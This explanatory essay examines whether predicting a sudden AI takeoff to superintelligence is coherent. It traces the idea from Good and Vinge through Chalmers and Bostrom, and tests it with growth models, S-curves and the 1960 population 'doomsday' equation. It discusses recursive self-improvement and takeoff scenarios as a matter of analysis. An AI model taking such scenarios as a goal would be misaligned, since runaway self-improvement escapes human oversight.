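# Is a sudden takeoff after human-level AI a coherent prediction?

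## What the prediction says and how it could fail to make sense

A takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Some people expect a sudden takeoff, lasting between a few days and about a year. They think that once AI systems match people, they will take over the work of building better AI systems, and each new generation will be better at that work than the last. The process would end in superintelligence, meaning an AI system far better than the best people at almost every cognitive task. Many critics think this is unlikely. Others object that the prediction can't yet be called likely or unlikely, because some of its terms have no clear meaning or because its parts are inconsistent with each other.

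### Where the idea came from

The event is popularly called "the singularity". In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no defined value, often because the function grows without limit near that point. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to history in *John von Neumann* (1958), an obituary of his friend. He recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs could not go on as before. His recollection is one sentence long and does not mention thinking machines.

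Von Neumann came closer to the later idea in his work on machines that copy themselves. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) recounts his view that a machine below some critical size can build only machines simpler than itself. He thought machines above that size could build more complex ones, and that the process could become "explosive".

The statistician I. J. Good also used the word "explosive" in writing about machine intelligence. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then of a baby, then of a baby Newton. They would educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. Good expected science to develop explosively at that stage, which he guessed would come in 1978. In an endnote,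 he defined "explosive" as far faster than anything that had ever happened in any science. This definition compares the pace with the past and involves no infinite quantity.

Three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good stated the idea in the form that lasted. An ultraintelligent machine would surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines than people can. Good argued that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence "would be left far behind".

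Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, applied von Neumann's word, *singularity*, to Good's machine in a January 1983 column for *Omni* magazine. This is the earliest use listed under *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction. Vinge compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole, and complained that it made realistic stories about the far future impossible to write. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), presented at a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor, he said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He read von Neumann as thinking of ordinary technical progress that runs ahead of human understanding, but he thought the essence of the singularity was the creation of something smarter than people.

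### Three claims under one word

By 2007 writers were using "singularity" to mean several things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an advocate of the intelligence explosion, divided these meanings into three schools in *Three Major Singularity Schools*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), and gave each school a modest core claim and a strong claim.

The school of accelerating change, whose best-known member is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. In its strong form, the school also holds that technology follows smooth, typically exponential curves, and that forecasters can therefore date future inventions, including AI, fairly precisely.

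Yudkowsky called Vinge's view the event horizon, after the boundary of a black hole. Its core claim is that minds smarter than ours would make the future different in kind from anything gadgets could bring. In the strong version, nobody can predict anything at all about a world with such minds in it. The argument is by analogy with chess, where you could predict a champion program's moves only if you played as well as the program.

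The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from Good. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction that has gone critical, and that intelligence surges to superhuman levels before physical limits stop it.

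Any of these could be true without the others. Technology could go on accelerating for centuries with no machine smarter than a person. A smarter machine could be opaque to us and still be bad at building a successor. Yudkowsky noted that the core claims support one another but the strong ones conflict. His example is a forecaster who describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That forecaster contradicts the event horizon, which rules out such descriptions, and also the intelligence explosion, in which progress leaves the old curve once machines set the pace. The event horizon and the explosion also conflict with each other, because someone who holds that the future after smarter-than-human AI is absolutely unpredictable can't consistently predict that intelligence will then rise sharply.

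Vinge drew on all three in 1993. He took his date from the hardware trend, his mechanism from Good, and his conclusion from the impossibility of predicting what follows. His argument mostly stays coherent because he extends the hardware curve only as far as the threshold and says he has only analogies for what lies beyond it.

Later uses are looser. In February 2025 Elon Musk declared that humanity was on the event horizon of the singularity, and in June Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that we were past it and that the takeoff had started. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all*, takes the phrase to mean a point of no return. If he is right, Musk and Altman were talking about irreversibility, whereas Vinge used the black hole to make a point about foresight, and a process can be irreversible without being fast or mysterious.

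The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, also distinguishes a core sense of the word from a very strict one. A singularity in the core sense is an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism, while the strict sense requires speed and intelligence to go to infinity within a finite time. That would require an infinite point, a finite date at which a quantity in a model exceeds every limit. The prediction of a sudden takeoff uses the core sense, which requires no infinite point, and adds a time limit.

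### The four parts of the prediction

The prediction has a starting point, a mechanism, a speed and a size, and people who seem to agree about it often differ on one of these.

The prediction starts from human-level AI, also known as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks. Individual authors set different thresholds. Chalmers asked only for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, whereas Good required a machine that outperforms everyone at everything. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports a November 2026 forecast by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which began from AI systems as good as the best humans at AI research. A system could pass one of these thresholds years before it passes another.

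The mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the work of building better AI, which then does that work better. The prediction depends mostly on this improvement in AI's ability to build AI. Zhang and colleagues adopt a classification in which a system that gets better at its tasks within a fixed framework shows only weak self-improvement. Strong self-improvement requires that the system get better at improving, and they judge that no deployed system has convincingly done so. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) deliberately uses "recursive self-improvement" much more broadly, to include cases in which humans still do almost all the work and cases in which the gains quickly fizzle out. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about current AI and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

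Predictions of the takeoff's speed vary widely, and only Vinge's is clearly sudden. He wondered what the world would look like a month or two after the event, "or a day or two". To be conservative, Chalmers allowed decades to get from human-level to somewhat superhuman AI and decades more to reach superintelligence, though he thought years would not be unreasonable for the second step. Patel expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, which allows about three years.

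Chalmers suggested that a superintelligence should be at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Vinge distinguished two ways a mind could be far above ours. A human-equivalent mind that runs very fast has what he called weak superhumanity. Strong superhumanity takes more than speed. He gave the example of a dog's mind run at enormous speed, which might not produce a single human insight even after a thousand years of a dog's life experience.

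Some of the four parts could easily be true while others are false. Human engineers might build a superintelligence with little help from AI, in which case the prediction would be right about the size of the change but wrong about the mechanism. Recursive self-improvement might work but level off slightly above human ability, or it might work but take forty years. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, divides the matter differently, into a quantity that grows, a claim that its growth accelerates, and a claim that this acceleration will bring a discontinuity in human history. His division makes explicit that "sudden" and "far beyond" both need a quantity that can be compared over time, which the four parts leave implicit. For Thorstad, that quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents.

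### Incoherent, false or unlikely

Suppose an estate agent forecasts that house prices in a town will double within a year. The forecast is probably false, but it is coherent, because we know what would make it true and can check it against the sales records in twelve months.

If the estate agent forecast that housing in the town would become "twice as good", without saying whether that meant size, warmth or distance from the station, the forecast would have no definite content, and a buyer could not bet on it or against it.

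Or the agent might promise that prices will double within twelve months and never rise by more than 5% in any one month. This forecast contradicts itself, because twelve rises of 5% compound to only about 80%. It sounds more careful than the original, and readers won't see the contradiction unless they do the arithmetic.

Or the agent might say that prices will double within a year unless something prevents it. No outcome could count against this forecast, because if prices stayed flat, the agent could say that something had prevented them from doubling.

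Three tests of coherence apply to the prediction of a sudden takeoff: whether it has definite content, whether its parts are consistent, and whether anything could count for or against it. Chalmers concedes that his argument assumes that intelligence is real and that one system can have more of it than another. Without those assumptions, he writes, the notion of AI above the human level "does not even make sense". The strong claims of Yudkowsky's schools conflict with one another, so a believer in "the singularity" can hold inconsistent views without noticing. Critics also see a contradiction in predicting an infinite point in a finite world.

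The "unless something prevents it" problem also arises, because sensible forecasters want to allow for wars and bans. Chalmers handles it by limiting "defeaters" to disasters, a lack of inclination, and active prevention. He explicitly rejects a definition that would include anything that stops a singularity, because it would make his conclusion nearly trivial.

Vinge's prediction is fairly testable. He gave dates and also described what people should expect to see if no singularity were coming. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers couldn't automate the increasingly complex work of design. I. J. Good's forecast, which named 1978, failed, but this at least shows that it was specific enough to be wrong.

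Good was wrong about the date of the starting point, but that doesn't refute the conditional claim that superintelligence follows soon after human-level AI. The prediction is most at risk of becoming untestable if the starting point is left undefined, because a proponent can respond to every year without a takeoff by saying that year's AI was not really human-level. Specifying in advance what counts as human-level would prevent this. Most failures of coherence can likewise be fixed by a better definition but not by more data, while a prediction that is merely doubtful needs more data rather than a better definition.

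### Kinds of growth

People on both sides speak of "accelerating" or "explosive" progress, which can mean several patterns of growth. Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, so its doubling time stays constant. In *On Singularities, mathematical and metaphorical*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, the physicist Richard Jones gives the example of engineers who make a device 20% better every year. The device improves by more each year in absolute terms, but it never becomes infinitely good.

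Super-exponential growth eventually overtakes every exponential. Some super-exponential growth is also singular, meaning it reaches infinity in finite time; hyperbolic growth is the best-known kind. Each quantity in the table takes two years to double for the first time.

| Kind of growth | Length of the first four doublings, in months | Time to grow about 1,000-fold | Infinite point |
|---|---|---|---|
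| Linear | 24, 48, 96, 192 | about 2,000 years | none |
| Exponential | 24, 24, 24, 24 | 20 years | none |
| Super-exponential but not singular | 24, 12, 8, 6 | just under 6 years | none |
| Singular | 24, 12, 6, 3 | just under 4 years | after 4 years |

The singular row is a thought experiment that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985 and that Ord retells. AI systems take over the research that doubles the speed of computers. Each doubling makes these digital researchers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes two years, the second takes one year, the third half a year, and so on. The total never exceeds four years, but the number of doublings before then has no limit. In the row above, the second doubling takes half of the original two years, the third a third, and the fourth a quarter. These times also shrink towards zero, but so slowly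 that their sum grows without limit. The quantity is therefore finite on every date.

The two rows begin with the same two numbers, so an observer could not tell the processes apart after two doublings, and after the third the difference would be two months. Shortening doubling times indicate that growth is faster than exponential for as long as they last, but they don't indicate that it will reach an infinite point. Ord is not sure that anyone working in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Researchers who use such models typically expect them to stop fitting before the date of the infinite point.

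The kind of growth also doesn't determine how sudden a takeoff would be. Ord considers AI that makes research ten times faster once, with no further acceleration. Each year would then bring a decade of progress, but the curve would keep its old shape. Conversely, if every doubling in the singular row took a hundred times as long, the curve would still reach infinity, but only after four hundred years, and the first doubling alone would take two centuries.

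## The case that the infinite point is a mistake

Critics of the singularity often start from a mismatch between the word, which literally implies an infinite point, and the exponential trends behind it. Kurzweil, who popularised the idea, calls his exponential trend the law of accelerating returns. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he expects AI to do everything a person can do by 2029 and puts the singularity in 2045, when people who merge with their machines will be a billion times more intelligent. That increase is about thirty doublings, and an exponential trend is still finite on every date, however many times it has doubled.

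### The moving knee

On an ordinary chart, an exponential curve seems to run flat for a long time and then turn sharply upwards at a bend called the "knee". Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, argues in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* that the position of the knee depends only on where the chart stops. People are nonetheless tempted to treat it as an event.

When a quantity starts at 1 in the year 2000 and doubles every two years, the date at which it seems to take off depends on where the chart ends. On a chart that ends in 2030, the top is about 33,000 and the curve doesn't reach a tenth of that height until 2023, so readers will see a takeoff in the 2020s. On a chart that ends in 2040, the top is about a million, the value for 2030 is only 3% of the way up, and the curve doesn't reach a tenth of the height until 2033, so readers will see the takeoff in the 2030s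 instead.

This happens because ten years of growth multiply the quantity by 32, so sliding the curve ten years to the left has the same effect as stretching it to 32 times its height. Every part of an exponential is a scaled copy of every other part. On a logarithmic axis, where each step up multiplies by the same factor, the curve is a straight line and has no knee. Kelly concludes that a singularity read off such a curve is an illusion that has always seemed near and always will.

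The computer scientist Ed Felten, in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, makes the same point with doubling times. A bank account that pays 1% interest doubles about every 70 years, an economy that grows by 3% a year doubles about every 23 years, and under Moore's law computing power doubled about every 18 months. The speeds differ, but none of these cases has a date when the growth changes character. Jones, on Soft Machines, doesn't find it absurd that technology's doubling times might shrink, since faster computers help engineers design faster chips. But the engineering problems also get harder as components shrink, and in his historical example, the industrial revolution, the rate of progress rose and then settled at the higher value.

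So nobody can infer a singularity from an exponential trend alone. The objection doesn't apply to singular growth, because a quantity that becomes infinite in 2040 does so however we stretch the axes. A curve without a knee can also cross a threshold that matters for reasons other than the curve's shape. A bath that fills at a steady rate still overflows at a definite moment, when the water reaches the rim. Those who predict a sudden takeoff think that human-level AI is such a threshold, and that growth changes once AI crosses it.

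Felten also wrote that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows super-exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments that human population once grew by 0.001% a year, then by 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. He didn't expect the rate to rise forever, but he asked whether growth could still reach 10% or 100% a year before it hit its limits. He thought most people would count that as a singularity.

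### Limits that early data cannot show

Physical growth has limits. Even a civilisation that spread in all directions at the speed of light would control a volume that grew only as the cube of time, and exponential growth eventually outpaces that. The usual model of growth towards a limit is the logistic curve, or S-curve, whose percentage growth rate falls steadily as the quantity nears a ceiling. The physicist Theodore Modis argues that technologies follow S-curves just as animal populations do. If so, a trend that looks like an endless exponential is only the early part of an S-curve.

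The data usually can't settle the matter in time. The three quantities below all start at 1 and almost exactly double in the first year.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 16 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 256 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 4,079 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 985 | 61,505 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 | 511,856 |
| 24 | 16,777,216 | 1,000 | 943,748 |

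In the early years, an S-curve falls below the matching exponential by about the same percentage as the share of its ceiling it has reached. An observer whose measurements are accurate to 5% therefore can't distinguish the two curves until the quantity reaches about 5% of its ceiling. By then, the exponential is only a little over four doublings from passing that ceiling.

Exponential growth and singular growth are also hard to tell apart from early data. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) imagine an observer who sees every improvement in AI software as it arrives, and who knows both the starting pace and how much acceleration to look for. If each improvement is 10% and growth follows the exponent they use for illustration, their formula implies that even this observer would need to see nearly thirty improvements to tell the two kinds of growth apart with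 a 5% risk of error. By then the software would be about fifteen times better.

The argument from S-curves rules out endless growth, and it shows that a good fit to past data is weak evidence about what comes next. But the first eight years of the right-hand column don't show whether the ceiling is at a million or a trillion, so they also give pessimists no grounds for saying that it is close. The ceilings we know from physics are remote. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations per second, more than a hundred doublings above a current AI chip. Costs and the growing difficulty of research will probably limit growth long before that, but they have to be studied directly because they can't be inferred from the shape of the curve.

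### The infinite point that fell due in November 2026

*Doomsday*, a 1960 paper in *Science* by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, gave Friday, 13 November 2026 as the date when the human population would become infinite.

Their model makes a small change to the standard one, in which a population of N people grows by aN each year, where a is the growth per head. If a is constant, growth is exponential. If a falls as N rises, because a crowded population competes for food, growth follows an S-curve, which fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes. Von Foerster and colleagues thought a might instead rise with N for people, because people communicate and a larger population could cooperate better against the hazards of nature. In *News just in*, a mathematician's account of the paper, Hart (2026) describes this advantage over bacteria as our ability to think.

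In the simplest version of the idea, a is proportional to N, so the population grows at a rate of cN² per year for some constant c. Calculus then shows that 1/N falls by c every year, so it reaches zero on a definite date, when N becomes infinite.

The authors collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found that the best fit was very close to this simplest version:

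N = 1.79 × 10<sup>11</sup> / (2026.87 − t)<sup>0.99</sup>

Here t is the year. The estimates typically differ from the curve by about 7%. Since the exponent is almost 1, the population roughly doubles whenever the time left halves, as in Solomonoff's thought experiment about computers. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

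The exact day was never a serious prediction. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who points out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the fitted date has a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The year looked more solid because the estimates converged on one date as data accumulated. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, using the evidence of his own time, could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

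| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population | Yearly growth the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion | 14% |
| Start of 2026 | 205 billion | 8.3 billion | 114% |

For a generation, the formula's population figures were slightly too low. Stuart Umpleby's list of the follow-ups in *Science* includes one from 1987 titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the figures were still too low in 1994, roughly halfway between the paper and its doomsday. After that, they quickly rose far above the actual population. For 12 November 2026, the formula gives some 60 trillion people, with about two square metres of land each.

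The formula assumed that growth per head would keep rising, but it peaked at just over 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%. This happened because people chose to have fewer children, as Cohen told Gibbs, and famine and lack of space had little to do with it. By 2026 the world was probably below replacement fertility for the first time, according to IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026). Larger populations still produced better technology, but these improvements no longer led to population growth as they had before.

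Von Foerster and colleagues remarked that they were extrapolating only 4% beyond their last observation. That is true in years, but the formula gives about five doublings between the time of Christ and 1958, and infinitely many more in the 69 years after that. Almost all of the growth predicted by any forecast of an infinite point lies outside the range of the data, however long the record.

Von Foerster and his coauthors may have known this. Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, describes it as tongue-in-cheek in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026). Rocha says it was meant to show that extrapolation fails for systems that regulate themselves, and to urge people to regulate population growth. The paper's subtitle makes the prediction conditional on growth continuing as before, and its last page calls for a "peoplo-stat" that would halve the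 birth rate. The news report *1960 Science paper predicted human population doomsday on Nov 13, 2026* (2026) puts the world's birth rate today at slightly less than half the 1960 level.

The failure is strong evidence against treating the date of a fitted infinite point as a real forecast, but much weaker evidence against the feedback loop, which seems to have sped up growth for most of recorded history. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, argues that slower population growth broke the loop, and that AI could restore it by turning money into researchers without needing more people. Li and colleagues likewise describe hyperbolic growth as back, "this time as a hypothesis about software".

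Researchers who use such models expect them to fail before the infinite point, and physicists treat infinities in their own theories the same way. Jones's example on Soft Machines is Sam Edwards, who described polymer molecules as threads that wiggle at every scale. His equations produce infinities because they let the wiggling continue below the scale of atoms, where it stops in real molecules, but the theory works very well at larger scales. Edwards had an advantage over forecasters because he knew the scale at which his model would fail. Nothing in the population data of 1960 indicated that the formula would hold for about three more decades and then fail.

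### Milestone charts

Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity" plots major events, from early life to modern technology, by how long ago they happened and how much time passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present.

Kelly, in The Technium, reports that when the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line, which stopped some thirty years short of the present, it implied that the singularity was already happening. Kelly thinks that someone who drew the chart in 1800 would have got the same result for 1800. This is plausible because the gaps between events must shrink towards the present on any such list. If an event happened a thousand years ago, the next one can't have come more than a thousand years later, or it would still be in the future. People also remember recent events in more detail, so a list-maker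 in 1800 would have given the steam engine and the spinning jenny the space that we give to the computer and the internet.

Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run historical trends, re-analysed the chart in 2018. He found that a hyperbolic curve with an infinite point in 2029 fits Kurzweil's milestones best, although Kurzweil describes the growth as exponential. A similar series by the physicist Alexander Panov gives 2027, close to the date for population. Korotayev reads these dates as turning points after which the pace of change will begin to slow, and does not expect an explosion in those years.

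We can count population directly, without choosing milestones, and the data support him on the slowdown but not on its timing. The growth rate peaked in the 1960s, about sixty years before the fitted date. If a quantity can't become infinite, a fitted infinite point marks the latest date by which the pattern must end. The pattern may end long before then, and the fit doesn't show whether growth will then slow or stay fast without accelerating further.

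### Forecasting past a horizon

Critics of Vinge's black hole metaphor complain that people who call the future hidden usually keep forecasting it. Kelly again cites Kurzweil, who says we can't imagine the world after the singularity but expects anyone who lives to see it to become immortal. If we can foresee nothing about that world, we can't foresee immortality in it. Kelly finds no other support for the prediction, because our minds may not be portable to machines and superintelligence alone may not overcome death quickly.

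The contradiction goes away if unpredictability comes in degrees. Nobody can forecast tomorrow's share prices, but investors know roughly how much prices swing and that they have tended to rise over decades. Someone who can't predict a single move of a champion chess program can still bet on it to win. Similarly, a forecaster might say that superintelligence will arrive soon after human-level AI and will be very effective, while admitting ignorance of what it will do. But under this weaker claim, the horizon no longer marks a special event, because markets and the weather are also partly unpredictable.

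Yudkowsky argues that people who believe in an absolute horizon can't also predict a sharp rise in intelligence. This objection depends on where the horizon lies. If it lies at superintelligence, the takeoff comes before it and the objection doesn't apply.

Kelly doubts that we would notice a transition. He imagines people around a campfire 100,000 years ago, one of them trying to convince the others that they have started talking. Language transformed human life, but nobody who lived through the change could see it as a break. That is plausible for a change spread over many generations, but people who lived through a one-year takeoff would remember the beginning and could compare it with the end.

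### Literal, metaphorical or nonsensical

In 2023 the journal *Philosophy & Technology* published an argument that combines most of these objections into a trilemma. The argument is against "singularitarianism", the view that a technological singularity is likely to happen soon and that we should act to make it beneficial, or at least harmless.

The opening premise is that the concept of a technological singularity has a literal sense, a metaphorical sense, or no sense at all. This is hard to deny, but the "metaphorical" category then includes both Good's intelligence explosion and a vague feeling that everything is about to change. An objection to one may not apply to the other.

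The premise about the literal sense is that a singularity is an artefact of mathematics that probably never occurs in nature. One of the paper's examples is water going down a drain. In a rough calculation, the water's speed is a constant divided by its distance from the centre, which makes the speed infinite at the centre. No water moves infinitely fast, so the formula must fail there. The premise seems right, but the example shows that little follows from it, because water really does speed up as it nears the drain. The author accuses Chalmers and others of relying on the literal sense while conceding that it is impossible.

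The argument depends mostly on its premise about the metaphorical sense of "singularity", which is just a radical, technology-driven transformation within a few decades. The paper takes the main support for this hypothesis to be the "argument from acceleration": technological progress has long been accelerating, it will probably keep accelerating for several more decades, and if it does, it will transform our bodies, minds and societies. The author replies that the same data fit an S-curve, so they don't settle whether the hypothesis is true. He also follows Modis in treating logistic growth as a natural law, which would make the hypothesis probably false.

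Those two replies are in tension, because if the data can't distinguish an exponential from an S-curve, the data also can't show that technology is on an S-curve that is about to level off. The author needs the natural law to show that, and he concedes that S-curve forecasts have methodological weaknesses. Even if the law holds, it only guarantees that there is a ceiling somewhere.

This matters for someone who predicts fast growth for a limited time. A forecaster who expects some measure of AI capability to rise a thousandfold and then level off already believes in an S-curve. In the table of S-curves above, the exponential takes just under ten years to grow a thousandfold. An S-curve with a ceiling of a million takes about half a day longer, one with a ceiling of 2,000 takes a year longer, and one with a ceiling of 1,000 never quite reaches that level. Using an S-curve instead of an exponential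 makes almost no difference to her forecast unless the ceiling is close to her target.

Part of the objection survives, because she can't learn from the curve that the ceiling is far away. She needs other evidence, about physical limits or how much better AI software could become. But she may not have been relying on the curve. The author finds it hard to imagine an equally influential argument that doesn't appeal to acceleration, yet Good's argument, which he quotes in full a few pages earlier, makes no use of a historical trend. It may fail for other reasons, but S-curves fitted to past technology don't answer it.

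The remaining premise is that if the concept is nonsense, then claims that use it are meaningless. The author adds that they would be unfalsifiable and therefore pseudoscientific, and he recommends that researchers drop the concept. He is suspicious of attempts to rescue it by redefinition, such as the economist Robin Hanson's use of "singularity" for any overwhelming departure from earlier trends. He compares them to Humpty Dumpty's claim that a word means whatever he chooses. The complaint about the word is fair, but a forecaster can address it by saying "takeoff" instead and fixing a starting point and a time limit. The author also allows that machines with superhuman intelligence could still arrive even if all talk of the singularity is nonsense.

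## How proponents defend a takeoff without an infinite point

Good's argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* comes down to three steps, one of which he left unstated:

1. An ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
2. (Unstated) Those machines could design better ones in turn, and so on, without the gains dwindling away.
3. So there would be an intelligence explosion.

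Ord notes that the repetition in step 2 is only implicit in Good's text. Part of it follows easily if more intelligent machines are always better designers. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it designs better than they do, so it can design something better than itself. Its successor is an even better designer, so the series never ends.

An endless series of improvements can stay below a fixed level of intelligence. Chalmers considers a case in which a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Each machine is more intelligent than the last, but none is even 22% more intelligent than the starting point. If every generation gains 10% instead, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. Good's conclusion therefore requires both that each machine can design a better one and that the gains don't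 shrink too quickly.

At a discussion in Berkeley, a teacher parodied Good's argument, and Chalmers retells the parody in his 2012 reply to critics. A superteacher surpasses every existing teacher at teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects one, probably because a teacher who is 10% better doesn't produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and because human brains can absorb only so much. Since Good's argument has the same form, its defenders must explain why designing machines is different.

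Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, had already written that an explosion would "clearly occur" once people had a machine "good enough" to design a better one. By the reasoning above, "good enough" has to mean able to start a series whose gains don't dwindle.

### From human level to superintelligence

Chalmers restated the argument as a series of steps so that critics would have to say which one they reject. He calls a system AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ if it is a superintelligence. He argues that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++.

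To show that AI is possible, he argues that the brain is a machine that engineers could eventually copy in a computer. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction is not extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying brains more accurately helps only up to a point, because a perfect copy is only as intelligent as the original. Machine learning, which produced today's leading AI systems, seems extendible, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

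The step from AI+ to AI++ relies on a premise that Good left unstated: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis. Under it, if one designer is 10% more intelligent than another, the best system it can design is at least 10% more intelligent than the best the other can design.

Chalmers says he can do without "always," the word that makes his thesis sound like a claim about infinity. The thesis needs to hold only for some class of systems, and only for a limited number of generations, such as a hundred. If superintelligence means a hundredfold increase, gains of 5% per generation would reach it in 95 generations, so it doesn't matter whether the thesis fails in generation 200.

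The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller gains reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions already exclude such a series, because each generation must improve on the last by at least a fixed amount. His reply is logically correct, but the dispute then becomes whether AI systems could keep producing such generations.

Chalmers offers little evidence for the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He says that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and an average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this is one observation from the early days of computing. Chalmers accepts that his case may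 depend largely on the thesis, and he regretted that none of the 26 commentaries on his article concentrated on it.

He also listed the ways in which the process could fail:

| Obstacle | How it would stop the process | Chalmers's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of intelligence | Humans are already close to the maximum | It would be surprising if evolution had only just reached the limit |
| No takeoff point | Higher intelligence is possible, but people can't build it | People can probably copy brains and then improve on them |
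| Diminishing returns | The gains shrink with each generation | Small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in results |
| Weak correlation | One ability explodes, such as programming, but others don't, such as making peace | A better designer could build systems that have the other abilities |
| Bad circumstances | A disaster happens, or energy or money runs out | Energy should last for many generations of AI+ |
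| Lack of will | People or AI systems choose not to build successors, or stop others from doing so | This is the likeliest obstacle, but it is far from certain |

The shortages in this list cause a problem, because Chalmers predicts superintelligence only if no such outside obstacle intervenes. He observes that most feedback loops in nature peter out for lack of resources, and he admits that the line between lacking the resources to do something and lacking the ability is blurry. If a takeoff stalled because AI companies ran out of chips, a defender could say that an outside obstacle had intervened, while a critic could say that the AI systems had never been able to improve themselves that quickly. Forecasters can avoid this dispute by stating in advance what resources they assume.

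### Faster machines and smarter machines

Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion, in which each generation is more intelligent than the last, from a speed explosion, in which each generation thinks faster. Either could happen without the other. An intelligence explosion need not be sudden: if each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last and takes two years to design, a hundredfold increase in intelligence takes 98 years. Solomonoff's shrinking doubling times are a speed explosion and require no gain in intelligence.

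Gains in speed and intelligence work well together. In Chalmers's example, each generation is 10% more intelligent and twice as fast, so it designs its successor in half the time. Speed and intelligence would both exceed every limit within four years. He says this process "would truly deserve the name 'singularity'", but concedes that the laws of physics rule it out.

The combination still has a large effect if speed has a ceiling. Suppose machines stop getting faster after ten doublings, at about a thousand times their original speed. The first ten generations take almost four years, and intelligence rises only about 2.6-fold. After that, each generation takes about 17 hours, so the other 39 take only four weeks. The hundredfold increase in intelligence takes four years and one month instead of 98 years, and nothing becomes infinite. This assumes that each generation still improves on the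 last by 10%, and that designers never have to wait for a factory or an experiment.

Chalmers also uses speed as a fallback, in case McDermott is right that intelligence can't rise much further. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. He thinks such a being would be as far above us as we are above a dog, if not a mouse. It would have to do the work of all those people while thinking roughly 160 million times as fast. Vinge, who doubted that a dog's mind would have a human insight however fast it ran, might say this being differed from humans only in speed. But its effect on the world could be enormous either way, and forecasts of a sudden takeoff are mostly about such effects.

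### The crossover

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom put the idea into a more general form:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, so if recalcitrance doubles, the same effort brings half the progress. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, complains that Bostrom gives no units for these quantities. Bostrom called the equation merely qualitative until someone specifies how to measure the quantities. It can't produce a forecast, but it separates the possibility that progress might speed up because more effort is going in from the possibility that it might speed up because the work is getting easier.

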